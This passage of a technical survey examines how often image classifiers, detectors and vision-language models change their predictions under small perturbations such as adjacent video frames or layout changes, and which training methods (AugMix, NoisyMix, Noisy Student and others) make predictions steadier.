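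To test whether the layout mattered more than the resizing, they made two pairs of images from each picture. The images in each pair differed by one pixel in height or width, but the layout differed in only one of the pairs. Across seven models and four benchmarks, answers switched between right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often when the layout differed. The gap was largest for questions about documents (7.3 points). This measure doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, and two of the models were tested on fewer than 100 pictures per benchmark.

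Lin and colleagues then varied the layout and the image separately in four of the models. Changing only the layout switched answers between right and wrong 3.6 to 7.9 points more often than keeping the layout and changing the image by one pixel.

In 59% of 300 errors caused by a layout change, the model could still read out the correct text or number when told what to look for.

Using the same layout for both images in a pair reduced disagreements by 3.3 to 9.0 points. The finer layout raised MiniCPM's accuracy by 3.0 points but required 38% more tokens. It barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy.

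## Do predictions flip between adjacent video frames?

A video contains long runs of nearly identical pictures, so researchers can test a classifier's stability without making shifted or noisy copies of a photograph. At 30 frames a second, the object, the camera and the light usually change very little from one frame to the next. Azulay and Weiss showed in 2018 that a network's predictions can jump between such frames, but they used only a few hand-picked videos.

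Two larger studies in 2019 both found that image classifiers sometimes recognize an object in one frame and miss it in another a fraction of a second away. The headline figures were about 3% for the best networks in one study and 8 to 15 percentage points in the other, a difference that comes mostly from what each study counted.

### Neighbours of a correct frame

Gu and colleagues used YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of about 380,000 unedited video segments, each 15 to 20 seconds long. They divided the videos into shots of a single object and picked one random frame, the anchor, from each of 56,209 shots. Each anchor's neighbours are the five frames before it and the five after it, at 15 frames a second, so the furthest are a third of a second away.

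The 24 networks were the same ones tested on shifted crops. They had been trained on anchor frames from other videos, but not on the neighbouring frames. Without this training, ImageNet networks were on average 27% less accurate on the task, which would have made it hard to separate instability from the effect of unfamiliar videos.

The score is the one they used for shifted crops, with a neighbouring frame x′ in place of the shifted picture. For a network f and an anchor x with the correct label y, it is

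$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x')=y \;\big|\; f(x)=y\big).$$

The score fell as the time between the two frames grew. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best networks lost about 3% for frames up to 0.3 seconds away. As with shifted crops, more accurate networks were also more stable.

Gu and colleagues compared these failures with adversarial attacks, which often limit the change to any single pixel value, typically to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In 10,000 pairs of video frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in a pixel value averaged 213. It was below 16 in only 1.6% of all pairs, and in less than 0.01% of the pairs in which the network got the anchor right and the neighbour wrong. If those failures came from the same 10,000 pairs, none of them had a largest change below 16, because a single pair would be at least 0.01%.

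Frames separated by these large distances can still look almost the same. When a black edge moves one pixel across a white wall, some pixel values change by 255, but a person hardly notices. Because the distances are so large, a defence that guarantees stable answers only within a distance of 16 would cover almost none of the failures in video.

### Frames that people checked

Shankar and colleagues pointed out that nobody had reviewed Gu's neighbouring frames. In a third of a second, the camera can swing away or the object can blur, so a classifier could reasonably change its answer. They built two test sets in which people checked every frame. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 anchors from a video collection with 30 categories, and YTBB-Robust has 2,030 anchors from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, all of which are also among Gu's anchors.

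Four expert annotators compared each anchor frame with up to ten frames before it and ten after it. They rejected a frame if the object's position, the background or the amount of blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one of the two frames. They saw one pair at a time, because people who watch a whole sequence can overlook large changes. They then discussed every doubtful pair and kept it only if a strict majority considered the frames similar.

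About 81% of the 71,660 pairs passed, which left 57,897 images in 3,139 sets. The median set has 20 neighbours.

The annotators also corrected the labels. YouTube-BoundingBoxes gives each frame only one label, even if it shows several objects, and 834 of the 2,030 anchors in YTBB-Robust (41%) needed more than one. If a clip of a person walking a dog had only the label "person", a network that switched to "dog" would be marked wrong. In the corrected sets, a prediction counts as right if it matches any of the frame's labels.

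### The worst frame in each set

Shankar and colleagues score a network on the worst frame in each set, a measure they call PM-k, for "plus or minus k frames". For each of N videos, let $y_i$ be the correct label and $F_i$ the set that contains the anchor and the reviewed frames within k frames of it. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{PM-}k}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\;\min_{x\in F_i}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y_i\}.$$

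The bracket is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is 0 if the network misclassifies any of those frames, so a video counts as correct only if the network classifies all of them correctly. PM-0 is ordinary accuracy on the anchors. PM-10 covers up to 21 frames, or about two thirds of a second of video.

Both sets use broader categories than ImageNet, so Shankar and colleagues assigned each relevant ImageNet category to a broader one. A change from "Siberian husky" to "malamute" does not count as an error, because both are dogs. The failures therefore exclude many of the flips that would matter least to a user.

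They tested 45 classifiers. This table gives the PM-0 and PM-10 accuracy of four versions of ResNet on each set. The "lost" columns show the share of correctly classified anchors that had at least one misclassified neighbour, which is the drop in accuracy divided by PM-0 accuracy. These columns are calculated from the paper's accuracies because some of its printed drops don't quite match them.

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Lost | YTBB-Robust | Lost |
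|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5%, 52.5% | 22% | 57.0%, 43.8% | 23% |
| The same, with JPEG compression in training | 68.8%, 53.2% | 23% | 62.3%, 45.7% | 27% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8%, 65.7% | 19% | 91.4%, 82.0% | 10% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8%, 70.2% | 17% | 92.9%, 84.7% | 9% |

Fine-tuning (further training) on frames from the same kind of video raised accuracy a great deal. On YTBB-Robust, it also reduced ResNet-50's drop from 13.2 to 9.4 percentage points. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the drop barely changed (15.0 points before, 15.1 after), although the network became 13 points more accurate.

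Whether more accurate networks look steadier depends on whether the drop in accuracy is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. These results are for networks trained only on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

| Network | PM-0 | PM-10 | Drop in points | Correct anchors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.4% | 32.0% | 17.4 | 35% |
| ResNet-18 | 61.9% | 41.5% | 20.4 | 33% |
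| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 22% |
| NASNet-A-Large | 77.6% | 62.1% | 15.5 | 20% |

NASNet, a much newer design, loses only slightly fewer points of accuracy than AlexNet. But AlexNet had far fewer correct answers to begin with, and it lost over a third of them, compared with a fifth for NASNet. The share lost is more comparable to Gu's score, since both start from correctly classified anchor frames, and it supports Gu's finding that more accurate networks are more stable.

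The failures were spread across many categories. For the fine-tuned ResNet-152, the median accuracy drop per category was 14.0 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, close to the overall drop, though lions and monkeys were especially hard. On YTBB-Robust, the median was 6.7 points.

Many networks fail on some of the same frames, but other frames evidently cause errors only in particular networks. For each video, Shankar and colleagues picked the neighbouring frame that most networks misclassified and tested every network on it. Accuracy still fell substantially, but by less than when each network was tested on its own worst frame.

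### Dissimilar frames, compression and frame rate

The dissimilar frames that human reviewers removed explain only a small part of the gap between PM-0 and PM-10. On the unreviewed frames, the fine-tuned ResNet-152's accuracy fell 16.2 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, from 80.3% to 64.1%, and 10.0 points on YTBB-Robust, from 88.1% to 78.1%. After review, the drops were 14.6 and 8.2 points. Even this reduction somewhat overstates the effect of dissimilar frames, because removing a fifth of the pairs also gives the network fewer chances to fail.

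Video compression is another possible cause. Shankar and colleagues reasoned that PM-k might pick out the frames that compression had damaged most, in which case training on similar damage would help. They tested versions of ResNet-50, each trained with one kind of distortion, such as Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression. None had a smaller drop than the ordinary ResNet-50 on either test set. Training with JPEG compression raised accuracy by 5.3 points on the YTBB-Robust anchors but by only 1.9 points on the worst frames.

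They also tested whether the drop depends on how the video files store each frame. Some frames are stored as complete pictures, while others refer to earlier frames or to both earlier and later frames. Leaving out the complete pictures hardly changed ResNet-152's drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust (14.4 points instead of 14.6). The drop was 10.2 points without the frames that refer only to earlier ones, and 12.2 points without those that refer in both directions.

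Shankar and colleagues conclude that differences in quality between frame types are not an important cause, but the evidence is limited. Leaving out frames gives a classifier fewer chances to fail, and only 415 anchors remained in the test with the 10.2-point drop. Every frame type is also compressed in some way, so the comparison cannot show what would happen without compression. In the earlier YOLOv5 test with a static scene, taking frames directly from the camera removed some of the variation but left most of it.

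ImageNet-Vid's videos run at 9 to 59 frames a second, so ten frames can last from 0.17 to 1.1 seconds. At the three most common rates, 25, 29 and 30 frames a second, the drops were 14.0, 12.8 and 16.6 points. The drop was largest at the fastest of these rates, so a few slow videos are unlikely to explain the result.

### Why 3% and 9% can both be right

Gu's score is based on one neighbouring frame at a given distance, while PM-10 counts a failure if the classifier gets any of about 20 neighbouring frames wrong. The two measures differ in the same way as testing one random shift of a photograph differs from testing many and taking the worst result.

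The other differences between the studies would mostly raise Gu's figure. Unreviewed frames include some with large changes, and missing labels make some correct predictions count as errors. Shankar and colleagues also attribute their larger drops mainly to the stricter measure.

If a network failed on each of 20 neighbours with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be

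$$1-0.97^{20}\approx 46\%.$$

The fine-tuned ResNet-152 lost only about 9% of its correct anchors on YTBB-Robust (8.2 of 92.9 points), so failures seem to cluster in a minority of videos. The degree of clustering can be illustrated with 1,000 videos that have correct anchors and 20 neighbours each. If 3% of the neighbours fail, there are 600 failures among 20,000 frames.

| How the 600 failures are spread | Videos with at least one failure |
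|---|---|
| At random | about 456 |
| Seven in each affected video | about 86 |
| Twenty in each affected video | 30 |

The middle row is close to ResNet-152's result. With these numbers, about nine videos in ten would have no failures, and the network would misclassify about a third of the neighbouring frames in the rest.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different networks and differently chosen frames. The 3% also applies to frames about 0.3 seconds from the anchor, and nearer frames fail less often. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. With independent failures at 1% per frame, 18% of correct anchors would still have at least one failure. The rate would have to be below 0.5% to produce ResNet-152's 9%.

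The conclusion is the same when the networks in the two studies are more closely matched. Gu's most accurate network was an Inception-ResNet-V2. Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture on Gu's training anchors, and its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 79.0% on YTBB-Robust. It lost 13% of its correct anchors, more than ResNet-152 did but far less than 46%.

We would expect errors to cluster within videos if some videos show an object from an unusual angle or in poor light, since all the frames in such a video are similar. Clustering also affects how much a system could gain by combining frames, because a majority vote over 21 frames corrects a few isolated errors but fails if the network misclassifies most of the clip. PM-10 gives a video with one wrong frame the same score as a video with 20.

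Neither study directly measured how often predictions flip. Both measures compare predictions with labels, so they miss changes from one wrong answer to another. Gu's score also leaves out changes from wrong to right, and PM-10 counts a video as wrong whenever the model misclassifies the anchor frame, whatever it predicts for the other frames. The drop from PM-0 to PM-10 is therefore a lower bound on the share of videos in which the prediction flips at least once, which is 14.6% for the fine-tuned ResNet-152 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The model misclassified the anchor frame in another 15.2% of videos, and the scores don't show how often its prediction changed in those.

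### Detectors lose objects too

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. Its usual score is mean average precision, which is 100 if the detector finds and correctly names every object, draws each box accurately enough and adds no false boxes. Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. For the PM-10 version of the score, they replaced each anchor with the nearby frame on which the detector did worst.

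| Detector | Boxes and names, anchor and worst frame | Boxes only, anchor and worst frame |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 62.8, 48.8 | 76.6, 64.2 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 63.1, 50.6 | 77.8, 66.3 |
| R-FCN with ResNet-101 | 79.4, 63.7 | 80.9, 70.3 |

The detectors' scores drop by 12 to 16 points when both boxes and names count, and by 10.6 to 12.4 points when only boxes count, so the detectors often misplace or miss an object as well as misname it. For example, one detector recognized a fox in the anchor frame but called it a sheep in a nearby frame. R-FCN's scores come from a smaller set of videos, so they are hard to compare with those of the other two detectors.

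Detectors can also flicker because they report an object only if their confidence exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, a fall in confidence from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the detection disappear, much as a small change in scores can flip a near-tie between two classes. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, uses "detector flicker" to mean that confidence in a visible object briefly drops below the threshold. Partial occlusion, motion blur, or a change in lighting or the object's size may cause the drop.

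Object-tracking software can make a short gap in detection longer. If it deletes an object after one missed frame and requires several new detections before showing it again, a single miss removes the object from the output for several frames. *Albireo* avoids this by keeping an object that it recently detected with high confidence for up to two consecutive missed frames. The limit stops it from continuing to report objects that have really gone, but the rule cannot bridge a longer run of missed frames.

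### Scores of larger networks

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks on test sets that included these two. For most of the networks, accuracy on the anchor frames (PM-0) predicted accuracy on the worst frames (PM-10) well. Even among networks designed or trained specifically to be robust, most did no better on the worst frames than their anchor accuracy predicted.

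Among accurate networks, they found one clear exception, EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network. It was trained on 300 million extra images using NoisyStudent, a method in which a network learns partly from labels that an earlier network assigned. Its PM-10 accuracy was higher than its PM-0 accuracy predicted, by 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points on YTBB-Robust.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and compared it with EfficientNet-L2 and with FixResNeXt-101, which was trained on Instagram pictures. Each table cell for a test set gives both PM-0 and PM-10 accuracy.

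| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Lost | YTBB-Robust | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixResNeXt-101 | 85.8%, 72.2% | 16% | 68.9%, 57.7% | 16% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.0%, 82.1% | 7% | 67.7%, 63.5% | 6% |
| CLIP with a final layer trained on ImageNet | 89.1%, 77.2% | 13% | 68.7%, 63.1% | 8% |
| CLIP choosing among category names | 95.3%, 89.2% | 6% | 95.2%, 88.5% | 7% |

The last version of CLIP had the highest accuracy by a wide margin, particularly on YTBB-Robust. Part of its advantage is that it could compare a frame directly with the word "person". The ImageNet networks have no such category, so Taori and colleagues had to count "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". This puts the ImageNet networks at a disadvantage on the anchor frames that has little to do with stability.

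The share of correct anchors lost is a fairer measure of steadiness, and by that measure CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 are about equal. Both lost a far smaller share than FixResNeXt-101, so training on a huge image collection doesn't by itself make a network steady on video. The two versions of CLIP use the same internal features, but one lost twice as many correct anchors as the other on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, so the way a network turns its features into a category evidently matters too.

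### Recent work on flicker

These scores date from 2021, and more recent benchmarks with similar aims mostly measure something else. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tests video classifiers against adversarial attacks. *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) uses "temporal consistency" to refer to the order of events, and tests whether vision-language models notice that two consecutive frames have been swapped. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) does count flips between a vision-language model's answer to an original picture and its answers to altered versions, but it uses still images rather than video frames.

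Frame-to-frame measurements are more common for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that the share of pixels in drone videos that changed label between consecutive sampled frames was 29.5%, 25.4% and 15.7% for three methods.

These percentages can't be compared with the share of pictures whose top class flips. When a drone moves, a pixel that showed a roof may show a road in the next frame, and its label should change. For one method, the researchers used scene depth and camera position to match points between frames. This lowered the share of changed labels, averaged over five scenes, from 30.2% to 26.2%, so camera movement explained about an eighth of the measured changes.

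Rewarding stability in video is also risky because the right answer can change during a clip. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation (2025)* evaluates networks that predict which parts of the space around a car are occupied. Its consistency scores rise when consecutive predictions are more alike, so a network could score higher by reacting too slowly to a moving object.

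Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, worked out how much a training method can reward stability before this becomes a problem. Let $\hat y_t$ be the prediction for frame t of a clip with τ frames, $y_t$ the correct answer, and δ the distance between two answers. Their training penalty, for undisturbed video, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\delta(\hat y_t,\,y_t)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\delta(\hat y_t,\,\hat y_{t+1}).$$

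The first sum penalizes errors, the second penalizes changes in prediction between frames, and λ sets the weight of the second. If λ is below 1/2, the correct answers provably always have the lowest total penalty. If λ is above τ − 1, a network that repeats its first prediction regardless of what happens in the video has the lowest total penalty.

Two three-frame clips show where these limits come from. Each error carries a penalty of 1, and each change of answer carries a penalty of λ. If the correct answers are A, B, A, a correct network changes its answer twice, for a total penalty of 2λ. A network that answers A every time makes one error, for a total of 1, which is lower if λ exceeds 1/2. If the correct answers are A, B, B, the correct network's total is λ and the total for repeating A is 2, so repeating A gives the lower total only if λ exceeds 2, which is τ − 1.

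Dutson and colleagues used this penalty to train small add-on layers that blend a network's output and internal features for the current frame with those from earlier frames. The original network stays unchanged. In image enhancement, the best version reduced variation between frames by up to about 35% and produced better pictures than the original network. They tested the layers on enhancement, noise removal, depth estimation and segmentation, but not on image classification.

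## Which training methods make predictions steadier?

The most effective training methods tested on ImageNet-P have cut flip rates by a third to a half without lowering clean accuracy. Like the video penalty of Dutson and colleagues, they train a network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same picture.

Training can reduce flips either by making the scores move less or by widening the leading class's margin, as the inequality on margins shows. Kalita and Singh examined 84 runs of convolutional networks and transformers and concluded that most images that flip have small margins. A method that only raises a network's confidence could therefore reduce flips as a side effect.

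### Matching a clean and a noisy copy

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, add random Gaussian noise to every pixel of a training picture x to make a copy x′. The network then minimizes

$$L_0(x)-\alpha\sum_j P(j\mid x)\,\log P(j\mid x') .$$

The first term, $L_0$, is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The second term, weighted by α, is large when the network gives a class a high probability for the clean picture but a low probability for the noisy one.

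This penalty depends on how far the probabilities move, whether or not the top class changes. Part of it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. In the earlier husky example, the husky's probability fell from 52.5% to 49.5% and the prediction flipped, but the divergence is only 0.0018. If the probability falls from 95% to 55% in a choice between two classes, the prediction doesn't flip, but the divergence is 0.41, over 200 times as large. The penalty therefore acts mainly on large movements and does little to prevent flips between nearly tied classes.

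The noisy copies don't count as extra labelled examples, because $L_0$ applies only to the clean picture. When Zheng and colleagues used noisy copies as ordinary training examples, the network's score on its main task, ranking similar images, fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with moderate noise and 5,065 with strong noise.

Stability training made Inception, a convolutional network, more accurate on compressed pictures. At a JPEG quality setting of 10, which damages a picture badly, its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 61.1% to 67.9%. At a setting of 50 it rose only from 75.1% to 75.7%, and on the original pictures it stayed at about 78%. Zheng and colleagues were also concerned about flips. They showed two nearly identical video frames to which a network gave "fox" probabilities of 27% and 63%, but they didn't report a flip rate.

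Hendrycks and Dietterich tested stability training in 2019. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for five epochs, using uniform noise at three strengths and three weights for the stability term. All nine combinations had a higher mean corruption error (mCE) than the ordinary network's 76.7, and none helped even on noise. The version that did best on the validation perturbations lowered the mean flip rate (mFR) from 58 to 57.

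A poor choice of noise strength is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. Zheng and colleagues got good results with a standard deviation of 0.04 (for pixel values from 0 to 1), within the range that Hendrycks and Dietterich tried. But the tests differed, since Zheng and colleagues tested classification only under JPEG compression, while ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) reported more positive results in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*. In their ImageNet experiments, stability training matched or beat ordinary data augmentation for some distortions and coped better with distortions absent from training.

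### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial logit pairing replaces the noisy copy with one that an attack has altered to cause an error. Logits are the class scores before the softmax. If Z(x) is the list of logits for picture x, x̃ is the attacked copy and y is the correct label, the objective, apart from the weights of the first two terms, is

$$\ell(x,y)+\ell(\tilde x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(Z(x),Z(\tilde x)\big).$$

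The first two terms penalize the network for misclassifying either version, as in ordinary adversarial training. The third penalizes the distance D between the two lists of scores.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that their training method raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 1.5% to 27.9%. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the network's accuracy to 0.6% with an attack that tried to force a particular wrong answer.

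The broken defence still made predictions steadier under ordinary perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 trained this way on Tiny ImageNet. Its mean flip probability was 41% lower, and its mean top-5 distance 40% lower, than without the defence. This doesn't contradict the attack result, because these perturbations weren't designed to fool a network. They give no corruption score for this network.

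The pairing term may not be the main cause of the improvement, because adversarial training alone also reduces flips. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports an mFR of 33.3 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 58.0 for the ordinary network. However, the adversarially trained network was much less accurate, both on clean pictures (63.9% against 76.1%) and on ImageNet-C (32.1% against 39.2%).

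### AugMix

Adding noise changes a picture in only one way. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, instead make copies that differ from the original in many ways but remain recognizable:

1. Distort three copies of the picture, each with a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of brightness levels.
2. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
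3. Blend the result with the original picture in a random proportion.

Training repeats these steps to get two different mixtures. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the network's probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, and M their average. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}\big[p_i\,\Vert\,M\big].$$

The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three predictions agree. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "dog" 90% for the original, 90% for the first mixture and 60% for the second. The average is 80%, and the KL divergences of the three predictions from that average are about 0.037, 0.037 and 0.105. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is their mean, 0.059. It cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10, for three predictions, whereas the term in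 stability training has no upper limit.

These are the 2019 results for ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Random operations only | 76.4% | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| AutoAugment (operations chosen by a search) | 77.2% | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| Noise in a random patch | 75.5% | 74.3 | 45.3 |
| Pictures repainted in other styles | 72.8% | 73.3 | 55.0 |
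| AugMix | 77.6% | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and repainted pictures | 74.8% | 64.9 | 38.9 |

AugMix had the lowest mFR and the highest clean accuracy. Its fall in mCE may be somewhat overstated, since the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 80.6 here but 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests. Longer training is probably not the main reason for the steadier predictions, because AutoAugment was also trained for 180 passes through the data but had an mFR of 51.7.

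Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in brightness and contrast, but kept rotations and shifts, which ImageNet-P tests. The overlap with ImageNet-P explains little of the gain. The average flip rate fell by 38% on the four geometric perturbations and by 33% on the other six, and the largest fall was on motion blur, from 62 to 30. The network trained with random operations alone had also seen shifted pictures, but its flip rate on translate was 42, compared with 43 after ordinary training.

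That network's training used the same operations as AugMix but neither the mixing nor the consistency loss, so those two additions together account for about three quarters of the fall in mFR (14.8 of 19.8 points). The experiments test the two separately only for corruption error. This table gives the error of a Wide ResNet, a network with more channels per layer, on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

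| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Random operations and mixing | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| All three (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The random operations brought the largest improvement. Adding the consistency loss to the version with mixing lowered the error by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.9 points on CIFAR-100-C. The loss may well account for a larger share of the reduction in flips, since it directly penalizes disagreement, but this ablation didn't measure flips.

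The next results are averages over four convolutional networks. The last column is the mean flip probability on CIFAR-10-P, the CIFAR-10 edition of ImageNet-P.

| Training | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% | 4.3% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 5.2% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

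CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another, made the networks slightly more accurate on clean pictures but made their predictions less steady. Adversarial training roughly halved the number of prediction flips but tripled the error on clean pictures. AugMix reduced flips further without such an increase in error.

### NoisyMix

NoisyMix combines AugMix with Mixup, which blends two different training pictures and their labels. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat, for example, gets a label of 70% "dog" and 30% "cat". NoisyMix blends either the pictures or their features inside the network, and adds noise to the result. If B stands for this blending and A for AugMix's distortion, the loss is

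$$L_{\text{blend}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(B(x_1,x_2));\;p(B(A(x_1),A(x_2)))\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the blended picture. The second term penalizes the network for changing its prediction when distorted copies replace the two original pictures.

Because the training includes noise, ImageNet-P's noise sequences no longer test unfamiliar changes. Erichson and colleagues therefore also report averages that leave out these sequences. In their ResNet-50 results, these averages are in brackets.

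| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% (42.3%) | 58.0 (57.8) |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 46.2% (48.4%) | 56.4 (58.7) |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% (50.5%) | 37.6 (37.2) |
| NoisyMix | 77.6% | 52.3% (52.4%) | 28.5 (29.7) |

Without the noise tests, NoisyMix's lead over AugMix in corruption accuracy shrinks by about half, from 4.0 to 1.9 points. Its lead in mFR shrinks much less, from 9.1 to 7.5 points, so most of the gain in steadiness does not come from training on noise.

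Mixup raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7 points but barely changed the mFR. In the same comparison, two other blending methods (Manifold Mixup and Puzzle Mix) and AutoAugment raised corruption accuracy by 4.7 to 6.5 points and lowered the mFR by at most 2.5. AugMix and NoisyMix, which both include a consistency loss, lowered the mFR by more than 20. This suggests that the consistency loss matters more for reducing flips than for corruption accuracy, although the methods also differ in other ways.

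A consistency loss may help only slightly, and predictions can become steadier without one. Stability training uses one but gained only one point, perhaps because its copies differed from the originals only by faint noise. In the AugMix experiments, training with noise in a random patch of the image, without a consistency loss, lowered the mFR from 57.2 to 45.3. Much of that gain came from the two noise perturbations, but the average flip rate on the other eight also fell, from 57.5 to 49.5.

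Erichson and colleagues also tested the parts of NoisyMix separately, again measuring only accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, a Wide ResNet scored 47.4% after ordinary training, 58.7% with blending and noise, 64.0% with AugMix's distortions and 71.9% with the full method.

### Larger networks and more pictures

Making a network larger can reduce flips without a new training objective. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that moving from DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-161 lowered the mFR from 56.4 to 46.9 and the mCE from 73.4 to 66.4. Moving from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 lowered the mFR from 52.4 to 43.2 and the mCE from 68.2 to 62.2.

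The Instagram networks that Orhan tested in 2019 help to separate the effects of size and data, because one of them has the same design as a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet. The Instagram networks were first trained with weak supervision, using users' tags as labels even though these are often wrong or incomplete, and then trained further on ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | mFR | mT5D |
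|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 66.6 | 46.1 | 70.5 |
| The same design, Instagram and ImageNet | 82.2% | 51.7 | 38.8 | 58.2 |
| Largest version, Instagram and ImageNet | 85.4% | 45.7 | 27.8 | 52.9 |

The extra pictures account for 14.9 of the 20.9 points by which the mCE fell and 12.3 of the 17.6 points by which the top-5 distance fell, but only 7.3 of the 18.3 points by which the mFR fell. The larger network accounts for the rest of each drop, so in this comparison it reduced flips more than the extra pictures did.

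Noisy Student is the method behind EfficientNet-L2's results on video frames. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, describe it in four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on labelled pictures.
2. Use the teacher to label a large collection of unlabelled pictures, without distorting them.
3. Train a second network of equal or larger size, the student, on both collections while distorting its pictures and randomly switching off parts of the network.
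4. Use the student as the next teacher and repeat.

The method trains the student to give a distorted picture the same label that the teacher gave the clean one, without a separate consistency term. In preliminary experiments, Xie and colleagues found that methods in which a network supplies its own targets during training worked less well on ImageNet. Early in training, such a network is inaccurate and uncertain, and training it to match its own outputs tends to keep it uncertain. Using a teacher that has already been trained avoids this problem.

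They started with 300 million unlabelled pictures and kept 81 million different ones after filtering. The table compares EfficientNet-L2 with and without the method.

| Picture width | mCE, without and with | mFR, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 47.5, 30.0 | 27.2, 14.2 |
| 299 pixels | 42.5, 28.3 | 23.7, 12.2 |

The headline mFR of 12.2 was measured on larger images, so 14.2 is the fairer figure to compare with the other scores in this section. It is still about half the 29.2 that Chen and colleagues reported for RepLKNet in 2024. Even without Noisy Student, EfficientNet-L2 had an mFR of 27.2, slightly better than the largest Instagram network, which was trained on far more images.

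Xie and colleagues acknowledge a small overlap between training and testing. The student's distortions include changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, and the Instagram networks were trained with changes in brightness and contrast. Xie and colleagues name ImageNet-C as the benchmark affected, but brightness is also one of ImageNet-P's ten perturbations. Translation is another, and they give the example that the student learns to put a shifted picture in the same category. The overall mFR doesn't show how much this overlap contributed.

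It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra pictures and how much from the distortions. In a smaller experiment with EfficientNet-B5, which didn't measure flips, the full method raised clean accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%. Without noise on the unlabelled pictures, accuracy reached only 84.3%, so the noise accounted for most of the improvement.

### Trials on video frames

Improvements on artificial perturbations may not carry over to video. Gu and colleagues tried six training techniques on their twelve architectures, with 25 settings for each technique, and measured how often a model that classified one frame correctly also classified a neighbouring frame correctly. No technique raised this rate for all twelve architectures.

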